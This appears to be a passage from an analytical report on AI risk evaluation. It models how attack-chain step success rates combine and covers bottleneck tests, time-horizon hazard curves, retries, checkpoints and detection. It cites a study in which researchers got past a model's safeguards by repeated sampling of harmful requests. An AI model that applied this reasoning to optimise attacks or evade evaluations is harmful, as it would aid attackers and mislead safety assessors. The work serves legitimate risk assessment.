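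In Kremer's model, workers have fixed skills, but people often do better work when they have more time. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and so has more time to test a strategy and understand the client's goals.

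A comparison of step scores can miss this effect. Suppose an attacker spends ten hours on each of the five steps, with the usual success rates, and an AI system takes over the first and last steps. The system is as good at them as the attacker, so the step scores show no uplift. But the attacker now has twenty spare hours. If ten go to the second step and ten to the third, and each extra ten hours allows another independent try, those steps' success rates rise to 0.96 and 0.84, and the whole-chain rate rises from 0.31 to 0.52. Even if the AI system succeeded at the first and last steps only 75% of the time each, the whole-chain rate would still rise from 0.31 to 0.36.

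An AI system can thus provide uplift even at steps it performs worse than the attacker does. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about firms. In its model, production follows a weakest-link rule, and AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. A firm may do best to include a step that people perform better, for instance if handing the work back to a person would cost more than the AI's lower quality. The gains therefore depend on how many steps suit AI and whether those steps are adjacent. Consistent with this, the researchers find that in existing automation, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

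Two AI systems with the same average step score could therefore give a human attacker different amounts of uplift if one is strong at three consecutive steps and the other at three scattered ones. Uplift may also increase in jumps. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once for automation to be profitable, even if the machines improve smoothly, and Demirer and colleagues find that better AI can at first bring lower returns. Both models describe firms that minimise costs or maximise output, so it is uncertain how far they apply to attackers.

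Effort freed by AI helps only if the attacker can use it where it is needed. In *GATE*, the tasks that AI has not automated limit the economy more when workers are slow to move to them. The equivalent for an attack would be a programmer who saves twenty hours on writing code but cannot use them for laboratory work because they lack training or a laboratory.

### Substitution in attacks and its limits

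Attackers can compensate for a weak step in several ways. Careful reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) can make later steps easier. If it raises the third step's rate from 0.6 to 0.75 and the fourth's from 0.8 to 0.85, the whole-chain rate rises from 0.31 to 0.41, even though the reconnaissance step's own success rate hasn't changed. An attacker who can't do a step may be able to buy the result from someone who can. If a purchase replaces the third step and works 95% of the time, the whole-chain rate rises from 0.31 to 0.49. Attackers with enough time can also make up for a lack of skill by retrying a step, as long as failed tries don't end the attack.

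Compensation changes the conditional success probabilities, but multiplying the new probabilities still gives the whole-chain rate, so compensation doesn't justify averaging the step rates. An analyst may mistakenly keep using a score of 0.6 for the third step when real attackers would pay to get past it.

But some requirements have no substitute. An attack on a machine without a network connection may need someone to get physically close to it, and a weapon may need a material that governments control. The Frontier Model Forum points out that restricted access to hazardous materials or specialised facilities would limit severe harm, and that tests of isolated skills leave out such barriers.

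A step is a bottleneck if an attacker can't get past it with money, time or another method. This can differ between attackers, since a government can build a facility that a hobbyist can't. It can also change if someone starts selling what used to require rare expertise. An analyst who treats a step as unavoidable is therefore assuming something about markets and physical access that tests of an AI model can't confirm.

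### Bottleneck assessments

AI developers already use this reasoning to decide whether a model is safe to release. In the bottleneck assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes, evaluators often use human specialists as the standard. If novices using the model stay well below expert level, developers can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. If the model lacks one or more bottleneck abilities, that can be enough to show that risk is low. If it has all of them, developers may add safeguards or run a *threat simulation assessment*, in which people or AI systems attempt a large part of the attack under realistic but safe conditions.

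An analyst needs the success rate on the bottleneck step to set an upper bound on whole-chain success, and "well below expert level" doesn't provide one. If experts complete the step 60% of the time and novices with AI complete it half as often, the bound is 30%, which is far too high to rule out serious risk.

The Forum also describes how a failed test can give false reassurance. Experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, so a model that is poor at devising new biological threats may still help attackers in ways nobody tested. A model that fails with today's tools may pass with later ones. Attackers may also combine models. Suppose one model succeeds 90% of the time at generating ideas and 20% at implementing them, and another has the opposite strengths. If the steps are independent, either model alone completes both 18% of the time, but an attacker who uses each model for its stronger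 step succeeds 81% of the time. Separate assessments would still find a bottleneck in both models.

Threat simulations measure success on most of the sequence directly, so analysts don't have to identify the bottleneck. One common design compares people who have access to the model with people who have only conventional resources. The difference between the groups measures uplift directly, but the Forum warns that the setup removes some obstacles that real attackers face, such as getting materials and access to a laboratory. The result therefore assumes the attacker has those things, and an analyst still has to multiply it by the chance that an attacker gets them. Simulations are also so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically to assess risk from AI in general, instead of for every model.

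### Google DeepMind's attack-chain framework

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied bottleneck reasoning to whole cyberattacks in March 2025. They derived seven typical attack chains from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks. They define a bottleneck as a stage where attackers face significant hurdles, and they looked for stages that take human attackers a lot of time, effort or expertise, or that are hard to repeat across many targets. They worked with outside organisations to build 50 challenges that test the skills these stages require.

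The researchers tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 12 of the 50 challenges, including six of the eight easy ones and none of the twelve hard ones, and succeeded in 16% of all runs. It completed some of the challenges it solved in only 5% or 10% of runs. The researchers judged it incapable of carrying out an end-to-end attack or significantly assisting a high-impact one. That judgment is out of date, since later models have completed entire simulated attacks, but the results still illustrate well how much the combination rule matters.

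The model solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30% in malware development, 11% in information gathering and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. The arithmetic mean is 22%, the minimum is 6%, and the product is less than 0.1%. None of these is the probability of completing an attack, because each percentage is a share of challenges solved, and the challenges were separate tasks of varying difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues reached their verdict by judgement and did not calculate a success rate for the whole attack.

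The differences between skills may also reflect how the challenges were built. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at operational security partly because those tasks rarely require long sequences of exact actions. If a real stage needs more actions than the challenge did, the model's success rate there could be lower than its score. The model's two most common failings were small slips in long sequences and reliance on generic strategies. Both could appear at any stage, which would make failures at different stages positively dependent.

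The framework identifies bottlenecks but then combines the results in a way that can hide them. Rodriguez and colleagues propose a "cost differential score" that summarises how much an AI model reduces attackers' costs, possibly as a weighted average across stages or attack chains. Adding stages together makes sense for total cost because attackers pay for every stage. If four stages cost $10,000 each and a fifth costs $60,000, halving the cost of the four cheap stages saves $20,000 and halving the cost of the expensive one saves $30,000. Weighting each stage's percentage saving by its original cost gives the correct total saving. The researchers mention the options of weighting stages by how common or critical they are, but these weights would generally give a different figure.

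Lower costs may also lead attackers to make more attempts, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly increased attackers' speed, scale and throughput. This fits an increase in attempts better than a breakthrough at a bottleneck.

### Telling the models apart

A single measurement of whole-chain success is not enough to show which model fits. If the steps in the running example succeed at their usual rates when tested separately, but the whole attack succeeds 47% of the time, well above the product of those rates, compensation could explain the gap. A shared cause such as attacker skill could also explain it.

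Evaluators could learn more by randomly choosing which steps to help with in each run. They could complete the third step in some runs, the fourth in others, both in some and neither in the rest. If the steps are independent, the whole-chain success rate in the running example would be 0.31 with no help, 0.52 with help at the third step, 0.39 with help at the fourth and 0.65 with help at both. Helping with both steps adds 34 percentage points, about 5 more than the two separate gains combined. Under a strict minimum model, helping with the fourth step would add nothing, whether or not evaluators also helped with the third.

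If helping with both steps raises the success rate by less than the sum of the separate gains, help with one step must also have changed the chance of passing the other, which would be evidence of compensation. Shared causes alone can't explain the shortfall. If help with each step affected only that step, the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains would equal the share of attempts that, without help, pass every other step but fail both of these, and that share can't be negative.

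The test works best on attacks with two weak steps. Detecting the 5-point difference in the running example with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would take about 2,700 runs in each of the four groups. If two steps each succeeded 30% of the time and the rest always succeeded, the difference would be 49 points, and a few dozen runs per group would be enough.

Comparing existing AI systems takes less work but is useful only if some have uneven abilities. A system with a success rate of 0.8 at all five steps has the same mean as the running example and nearly the same product, 0.33 compared with 0.31, so comparing those two would be of little use. A system with four steps at 0.98 and one at 0.08 also averages 0.8, but its product is only 0.07. If it completed the attack about as often as the others, it would probably be getting past its weak step in some way that the step test didn't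 capture.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests a version of this comparison, using threat simulations to calibrate bottleneck tests. If models fail a bottleneck test but regularly succeed in a realistic simulation, either the test is harder than the real step or attackers don't need that step.

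## How failure accumulates over long tasks

A single step of an attack can contain dozens or hundreds of small actions, such as running a command, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Evaluators rarely have a success rate for each action, so analysts model how the chance of failure grows with the length of the task. They can then use the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time to estimate its success rate at other lengths.

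### A constant error rate

In the simplest model, every action succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and any error ends the task. The chance of completing n actions is then pⁿ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task that the system completes at that rate:

n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A system that gets 99% of actions right has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single actions, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long. If the system has to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50%, 99% accuracy per action is enough for only 22 actions.

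If each of the five steps in the running example consists of 20 actions, the third step's success rate of 0.6 corresponds to 97.5% accuracy per action, and the first step's rate of 0.9 corresponds to 99.5%. An evaluator who scored single actions would see a gap of only two percentage points between the easiest step and the hardest.

### Ord's half-life

Counting actions is an awkward way to measure a task's length, because two systems may need different numbers of them for the same task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses the time a human expert would need. It fits a curve to each system's success rates on tasks of different lengths. The system's *time horizon* is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works. AI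 systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI system fails at a constant rate for each minute a human would need. Its *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next short stretch given no failure so far, stays the same throughout the task. Success then declines with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the time horizon is a half-life. For a task of length t and a half-life of h:

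P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

A system with a four-hour half-life succeeds at 50% of four-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and 6% of sixteen-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the success rate. The estimate doesn't depend on how an analyst divides the task, so an eight-hour attack has a 25% chance of success whether it is treated as one task, two four-hour stages or 480 one-minute actions.

Ord applied the model to METR's results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. He drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six AI systems and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, which have two adjustable parameters instead of one. He did not run a formal statistical comparison. The model predicts that a system's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon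 of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

Human success rates did not fit the constant-hazard model. People succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts 0.4% at twelve hours, which is eight half-lives, but the actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for four half-lives.) Ord suggested that people may be better than AI at correcting mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

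### Hamilton's reanalysis

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard changes as tasks get longer. He fitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, which adds a second parameter called the shape, κ:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

A shape of 1 gives Ord's model. The hazard rises over time if the shape is above 1, as for a car part that wears out, and falls if the shape is below 1, so something that has survived for a while becomes less likely to fail in the next minute.

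Hamilton found shapes below 1 for every AI system and for people, with estimates of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AI systems and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord describes the AI shapes as clustered around 0.6 and notes that every one is significantly below 1. He found this consistency more persuasive than the improved fit, since an extra parameter always improves the fit, and accepted that his constant-hazard model was probably wrong. Hamilton was cautious about the exact values because he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data and considered the risk of overfitting high.

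The choice of curve makes little difference near the horizon and a large difference far from it. For a system with a four-hour horizon, the predicted success rates are:

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.9 | Weibull, shape 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 94% | 88% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 82% | 74% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
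| 8 hours | 25% | 27% | 35% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 9% | 20% | 20% |

The last column uses METR's logistic formula, 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β), with a slope β of 1, which makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 almost matches it at eight and sixteen hours, so it is hard to tell from the data which is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven AI models better and the logistic curve seven others. METR (2026) reviewed its modelling choices and found that the two curves predict success about equally well on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The curves differ at very high reliability, where Ord calculates that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's.

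### A falling hazard or a mixture of tasks

Hamilton and Ord took a shape parameter below 1 to mean that AI systems become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. But METR scores each run only as a success or a failure, and its curves compare tasks of different lengths rather than following one task from start to finish.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an AI system, with a half-life of twelve hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of two hours. The hazard is constant within every task. The average success rate is 52% at four hours, 35% at eight and 20% at sixteen, almost exactly the Weibull figures for a shape of 0.6. At sixteen hours, the system still completes 40% of the easy tasks but almost none of the hard ones, so the average falls at the slower rate of the easy tasks.

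Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao's preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. If the tasks vary enough, such a curve could come even from tasks that each have a rising hazard. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty with constant hazards, the fitted shape was 0.53.

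METR's results show that tasks of similar length vary a lot in difficulty for AI systems. GPT-5 has a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within a task, a system is exactly as likely to succeed in both of two four-hour runs as in one eight-hour run of the same difficulty, because it faces eight hours of risk either way. In the mixture example, both happen 35% of the time. If the hazard fell during a task, the second four hours would be safer than the first, so one long success would be more likely than two short ones. The reverse would be true if the hazard rose.

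Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no AI model with a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the comparison pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. For that result, Zhao paired runs from separate batches, because runs launched together may share a technical fault, which could make a constant hazard look like a rising one. In the newer release, the same comparison pointed to a rising hazard for three of five leading models. When Zhao counted only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models showed a significant effect.

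Zhao's analysis shows that METR's curves are not evidence of a hazard that falls within tasks, but these results don't establish that the hazard rises. Zhao reports failing to detect a falling hazard, not finding evidence against one. The analysis assumes, among other things, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. An apparent rise could also mean that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an AI system.

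To settle the question, evaluators would have to observe the same task at several lengths. They could also start runs from a prepared state halfway through eight-hour tasks. If the hazard falls with progress, as the Weibull curve suggests, the system would complete about 70% of these runs. If the mixture in the example is the explanation, the system would complete about 52%, the same as for any four-hour task, because the runs would include hard tasks that it would usually have failed before the halfway point.

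### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues built a task they could lengthen without changing what each step required. They gave a model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan, and it didn't have to know anything beyond the list.

The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. If its error rate had been constant, its accuracy would have been about 95.5% or less on each turn, well below its accuracy at the start.

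To find out why, the researchers edited the record of each model's earlier answers. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a longer record lowers accuracy somewhat by itself. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more wrong answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) stayed almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*, and suggest it happens because models learn to continue text in the way that best fits what came before.

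Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not show self-conditioning. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing older turns from the record helped non-reasoning models, but telling them to check their earlier answers gave mixed results. An attacker would probably use a reasoning model, so self-conditioning may matter less in practice than the main experiment suggests.

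The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read through failed runs on three benchmarks for AI agents and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging which steps were correct is subjective in such tasks.

An error can make later actions more likely to fail only if the attempt continues after it, as when an attacker notes down a wrong detail and carries on. If every error ends the attempt, the conditional success probabilities describe only attempts with no earlier errors. Suppose the rates in the running example apply to error-free attempts, but half of all attempts pick up a non-fatal error during the first step, which lowers every later rate by 0.1. Those attempts succeed 18% of the time instead of 31%, and the overall success rate falls to 24%.

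Later experiments also found that errors did not occur independently at a constant rate, though not all found the same cause. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had leading models repeat simple operations, such as replacing letters or adding integers. Accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate would predict and collapsed around a characteristic length. They rejected the hypothesis of independent errors for every model and task studied.

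Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested separate abilities over long runs. As a run went on, models made more errors in recognising records they had already seen, mainly because the earlier copy was further back and because they mistook new records for old ones. They kept count without error, and their handling of the current record stayed roughly stable. But when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step, the count failed in every run. The inserted text was not a record of mistakes, so this experiment doesn't replicate the finding about self-conditioning.

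An earlier error can help if the AI system notices and fixes it. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types.

### Estimating an attack's length

To apply these curves to an attack, an analyst needs the AI system's time horizon and the number of hours a human expert would take to carry out the attack. Both are uncertain. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the hazard is constant, the system's estimated chance of completing an eight-hour attack is 32%, but it is 5% at the low end of that interval and 76% at the high end.

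Stronger systems are harder to measure because METR has too few tasks difficult enough for them. In January 2026, METR (2026) noted that its enlarged set of tasks still contained relatively few that the latest models couldn't do. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours.

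The attack's length is also a guess. For many of METR's longer tasks, no one has recorded a human completion time, so researchers estimate it. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. An estimate for an attack is unlikely to be more accurate, since experts can rarely time themselves on the real thing. If the estimate is eight hours, a fourfold error in either direction gives a range of two to 32 hours. Over that range, the success rate of a system with a four-hour horizon falls from 71% to 0.4% with a constant hazard, or from 63% to 9% with a shape of 0.6. At eight hours, the two curves differ by only ten percentage points, so a better estimate of the length would help more than a better choice of curve.

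Counting actions instead of hours avoids part of this problem. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) measured length as the number of actions in the best available solution and tested eight models on 120 tasks from six families. Within a family, the success rate fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest (95% confidence interval: 29 to 58 points). The paper notes that this doesn't prove that length causes failure, since longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

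The horizon also has to be measured on tasks like those in the attack. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks. If a stage of the attack needs an ability like this, a horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of whether the system will complete that stage. Difficulty also varies among tasks of the same type and length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) finds that accounting for this variation lowers 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten.

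Variation in difficulty also affects how an analyst can divide an attack into stages. With a shape of 0.6, the curve gives an eight-hour attack a 35% chance of success, but multiplying the rates for two four-hour stages gives 25%. In the mixture example, the attack succeeds 35% of the time if a shared cause makes both stages easy or both hard, and 27% if their difficulties are unrelated.

The curves can give a rough range for the probability of success when an attack's length is close to the system's horizon. They are much less useful for showing that a long attack is too unlikely to worry about. A system with a four-hour horizon would complete a forty-hour attack 0.1% of the time with a constant hazard and 6% of the time with a shape parameter of 0.6. No task in METR's set is long enough to show which figure is more accurate.

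## Repeated attempts and what a failure erases

A success rate for one attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can try again. How much retries add to that risk depends on whether a failure wipes out earlier progress, whether the obstacle that stopped one attempt will also stop the next, and whether defenders notice.

### Where the retries are allowed

In the running example, with step rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, one attempt at the whole chain succeeds 31% of the time. Three independent attempts from the beginning all fail with probability 0.69³, or 0.33, so at least one succeeds 67% of the time. If the attacker can instead try each step up to three times and keep the steps already completed, the step rates become 0.999, 0.992, 0.936, 0.992 and 0.999, and the whole chain succeeds 92% of the time. An attacker who had to start again after every failure would need seven attempts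 to do as well.

The second attacker also needs fewer tries on average. If each go at a single step counts as one try, allowing up to three tries at each step takes 6.1 on average, while three attempts at the whole chain take 7.4. Retrying a step repeats only the step that failed, whereas much of the effort in starting again goes to repeating steps the attacker had already passed.

Under *full reset*, any failure sends the attacker back to the first step. Under *full retention*, a failure uses up one try, but the attacker keeps all completed steps. The table shows the chance of completing the running example within a fixed *attempt budget*, the number of tries an attacker can make before stopping or being stopped. The middle column is for an attacker who keeps the first three steps once all three are done.

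| Tries at single steps | Full reset | Progress kept after third step | Full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

Five tries leave no room for a failure, so the rules give the same success rate. A sixth try doubles that rate under full retention, because it makes up for one failure at any step. Under full reset, it helps only if the failure comes at the first step, since a later failure leaves too few tries to complete the chain from the start.

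Defenders partly determine how much progress an attacker loses after a failure. In *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021), a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, Outkin, Schulz and colleagues distinguish complete disruption, which sends an attacker back to the beginning, from partial disruption, which sends the attacker back to some earlier step. Because defenders are one of the main reasons attackers lose progress, success rates measured on a simulated network without them may reflect attackers keeping more of their progress than real attackers would.

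### When each step rarely succeeds

The gap between the rules is much larger for difficult attacks. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give approximations for an attack with n steps that each succeed with a small probability p, when the attacker can make B tries:

full reset: P(whole-chain success) ≈ B × pⁿ

full retention: P(whole-chain success) ≈ (B × p)ⁿ ÷ n!

Under full reset, the attacker needs n successes in a row. Such a run can start at almost any of the B tries, and each start leads to a complete run with probability pⁿ. Under full retention, the n successes can fall anywhere among the B tries. There are about Bⁿ ÷ n! ways to place them, each with a probability of about pⁿ.

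Suppose an attack has four steps that each succeed once in 1,000 tries, and the attacker has 100 tries in total. The chance of completing the attack is about one in ten billion under full reset and about four in a million under full retention, which is about 40,000 times higher.

Doubling the number of tries doubles the risk under full reset but multiplies it by 16 under full retention. Risk models that multiply the number of attempts by a success rate per attempt therefore suit full reset. They work under full retention only if an "attempt" means an attacker's entire campaign against a target, including retries. Counting each retry as a separate attempt under full retention will underestimate how fast risk grows with more tries.

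Both formulas are accurate only when success is rare. The formula for full retention works only while B × p is well below 1. With 1,000 tries in the same example, B × p equals 1 and the formula gives 4.2%, but the true figure is 1.9%. For rates as high as those in the running example, an analyst has to calculate the exact probabilities, as in the table above.

B counts tries at single steps. For m attempts that each start at the first step, the chance that at least one succeeds is exactly 1 − (1 − P)ᵐ, where P is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The two counts are nearly equal when p is tiny, because almost every attempt ends at its first step, but in the running example an attempt uses 3.4 tries on average. An evaluator has to settle both the unit and the reset rule before using failed tests to certify that the risk is low.

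### Checkpoints

Most real attacks probably fall between the two extremes. An attacker might keep some gains after a failure and lose others. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues represent this with checkpoints, points at which the attacker's progress becomes permanent. A failure sends the attacker back to the latest checkpoint, so each stretch between checkpoints has to be completed without a failure. If there are a stretches and all of them are hard to complete within the budget, the approximation becomes:

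P(whole-chain success) ≈ Bᵃ × pⁿ ÷ a!

This is the formula for full reset when there is one stretch, and the formula for full retention when there are n. In the four-step example with 100 tries, a single checkpoint gives about a five in a billion chance of success, which is 50 times the chance under full reset and about 1/800 of the chance under full retention.

The position of the checkpoint matters a lot when the attacker has a large budget of tries, but makes almost no difference when the budget is small, because the formula then depends only on the number of stretches. A single step takes about 1,000 tries to complete, an unbroken stretch of two steps about a million, and a stretch of three about a billion. With 100,000 tries and a checkpoint after the second step, the attack succeeds about 0.5% of the time. If the checkpoint comes after the first step instead, the attacker almost certainly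 reaches it, but completes the remaining three-step stretch only about 0.01% of the time.

A persistent attacker is therefore limited mainly by the longest stretch without a checkpoint. Step scores don't show how long that stretch is, so an analyst has to ask people who know the attack what an attacker would lose by failing at each point.

### Obstacles that stay in place

The calculations so far give every new try the same chance of success as the first, but whatever made the first try fail is often still there. Suppose the third step can never succeed on 20% of targets, because they lack the weakness it depends on, and succeeds 75% of the time on the others. Its average rate is still 0.6. At least one of three independent tries at 0.6 would succeed 94% of the time, but here the figure is 79%, and more tries cannot raise it above 80%.

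If the attacker has three tries at each step, those impossible targets lower the running example's whole-chain success rate from 0.92 to 0.77. If the attacker instead has three tries at the whole chain, the rate falls only from 0.67 to 0.62, partly because many failures happen at other steps, where trying again still helps.

With one run per target, the step score would be 0.6 with or without the impossible targets. Two runs per target would reveal the difference, because both runs would succeed on 45% of targets with the impossible ones included, compared with 36% if tries were independent and every target had a success rate of 0.6.

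The general rule for the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

P(success within k tries) = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

Here p is the success rate on a particular target, and E is the average over targets. AI researchers call this quantity pass@k. When success rates vary across targets, retries fail more often than the average rate would suggest, because hard targets make up a growing share of the targets that remain. Assuming that tries are independent therefore overstates the benefit of retrying.

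Shared causes have the opposite effect on steps in sequence, where assuming independence makes the estimate too low. An analyst who assumes independence across both steps and attempts can therefore err in either direction. In the earlier example, half the attackers succeed at each of five steps with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5. Multiplying the average step rates and treating repeated attempts as independent gives a 0.42 probability of at least one success in three attempts at the whole chain, and 0.84 in ten. The true figures are 0.51 and 0.64. The estimate is too low for three attempts because it understates how often the stronger attackers complete the chain, and too high for ten because the weaker attackers usually keep failing.

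The order of the calculation matters for the same reason. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. They describe an AI agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. With five tries at each task, it would succeed on 75% of tasks, whereas putting the 35% average into the formula gives 88%.

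Milletarì and Kundu also explain how to estimate pass@k from test runs. Suppose a system succeeds in two of ten runs on a task. To estimate its chance of success in three tries, the evaluator finds the share of all possible groups of three runs that contain a success, which is 53%. Calculating directly from the observed 20% rate gives 49%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. The grouping method can't estimate the success rate for more tries than there were runs, and if no run succeeded, its estimate is zero for any number of tries. A real attacker might make far more tries than the evaluator could run.

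### Repeated sampling of language models

Data from language models fit this account well. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed two experiments with many tries per task. In one, small language models attempted 128 maths problems. In the other, researchers tried to get leading AI systems to comply with 159 harmful requests.

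On each problem or request, the chance that every try had failed fell exponentially as tries increased, as it would for independent tries with a fixed success rate. The average over the whole set fell much more slowly, following a power law, in which each tenfold increase in tries divides the remaining failures by the same factor. Schaeffer and colleagues show that such a curve appears when enough problems have success rates very close to zero.

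Repeated tries can leave many more problems unsolved when success rates vary from problem to problem. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k tries is 1 ÷ (k + 1), which is 9% after ten tries and 1% after 99. If every problem had the same 50% success rate, 0.1% would remain unsolved after ten tries.

One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law. The researchers got past its safeguards on every request within the allowed number of tries. No request was hard enough to produce the slow decline, so the failure rate fell faster. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) covers the opposite possibility by including a maximum success rate that more tries can't exceed, like the 80% limit above. It uses a spread of easy and difficult tasks to reproduce the pass@k curves of several models.

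Test runs give the least information about the hardest tasks, yet those tasks determine what happens after many tries. After 100 failed runs, a task with a true success rate of 1 in 10,000 looks the same as an impossible one, but an attacker with 50,000 tries would almost certainly complete it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) presents this as a problem for companies and regulators, since sampling a model thousands of times on every task is often too expensive. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest estimating how single-try success rates are distributed and extrapolating from that. On artificial data, this cut the error in the power law's exponent roughly tenfold compared with extending the observed curve. The method still relies on an assumed shape for the distribution near zero, where there is almost no data to check it.

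Raising a model's single-try success rate doesn't always raise its success rate over many tries. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on business tasks. Training raised its single-try success rate in all five areas tested, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. With five tries per task, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it had almost disappeared. Training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do. A similar improvement in an attack step would help an attacker who gets one chance much more than one who can retry freely.

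The effect of permanent obstacles also depends on whether the attacker needs to hit a particular target. In the example with impossible targets, one failure raises the chance that the target is impossible from 20% to 50% and lowers the next try's chance of success from 60% to 37.5%. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, prove that when a language model works through a large set of problems of unknown difficulty, it solves the most for a given number of tries if it moves on to a new problem after every failure. In the example, switching targets after every failure gives 0.60 successes per try, compared with 0.48 for making up to three tries on each target.

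So an obstacle that protects one organisation completely may do little to reduce the total number of victims. The proof assumes that starting on a new problem takes no more effort than retrying an old one. But an attacker who has completed four steps, and can keep that progress while retrying the next, would lose it by moving on.

### Detection as a competing risk

Each failed try also gives defenders a chance to notice the attack. Statisticians call detection a *competing risk*, an event that can end the process before the outcome of interest happens. Suppose defenders catch each failed try with probability d, and being caught ends the attack. A try at a step then has three possible results. It succeeds with probability p, it fails and defenders catch it with probability (1 − p)d, or it fails unnoticed and the attacker is back where the try began. The attacker keeps going until one of the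 first two happens, so:

P(step eventually succeeds) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d)

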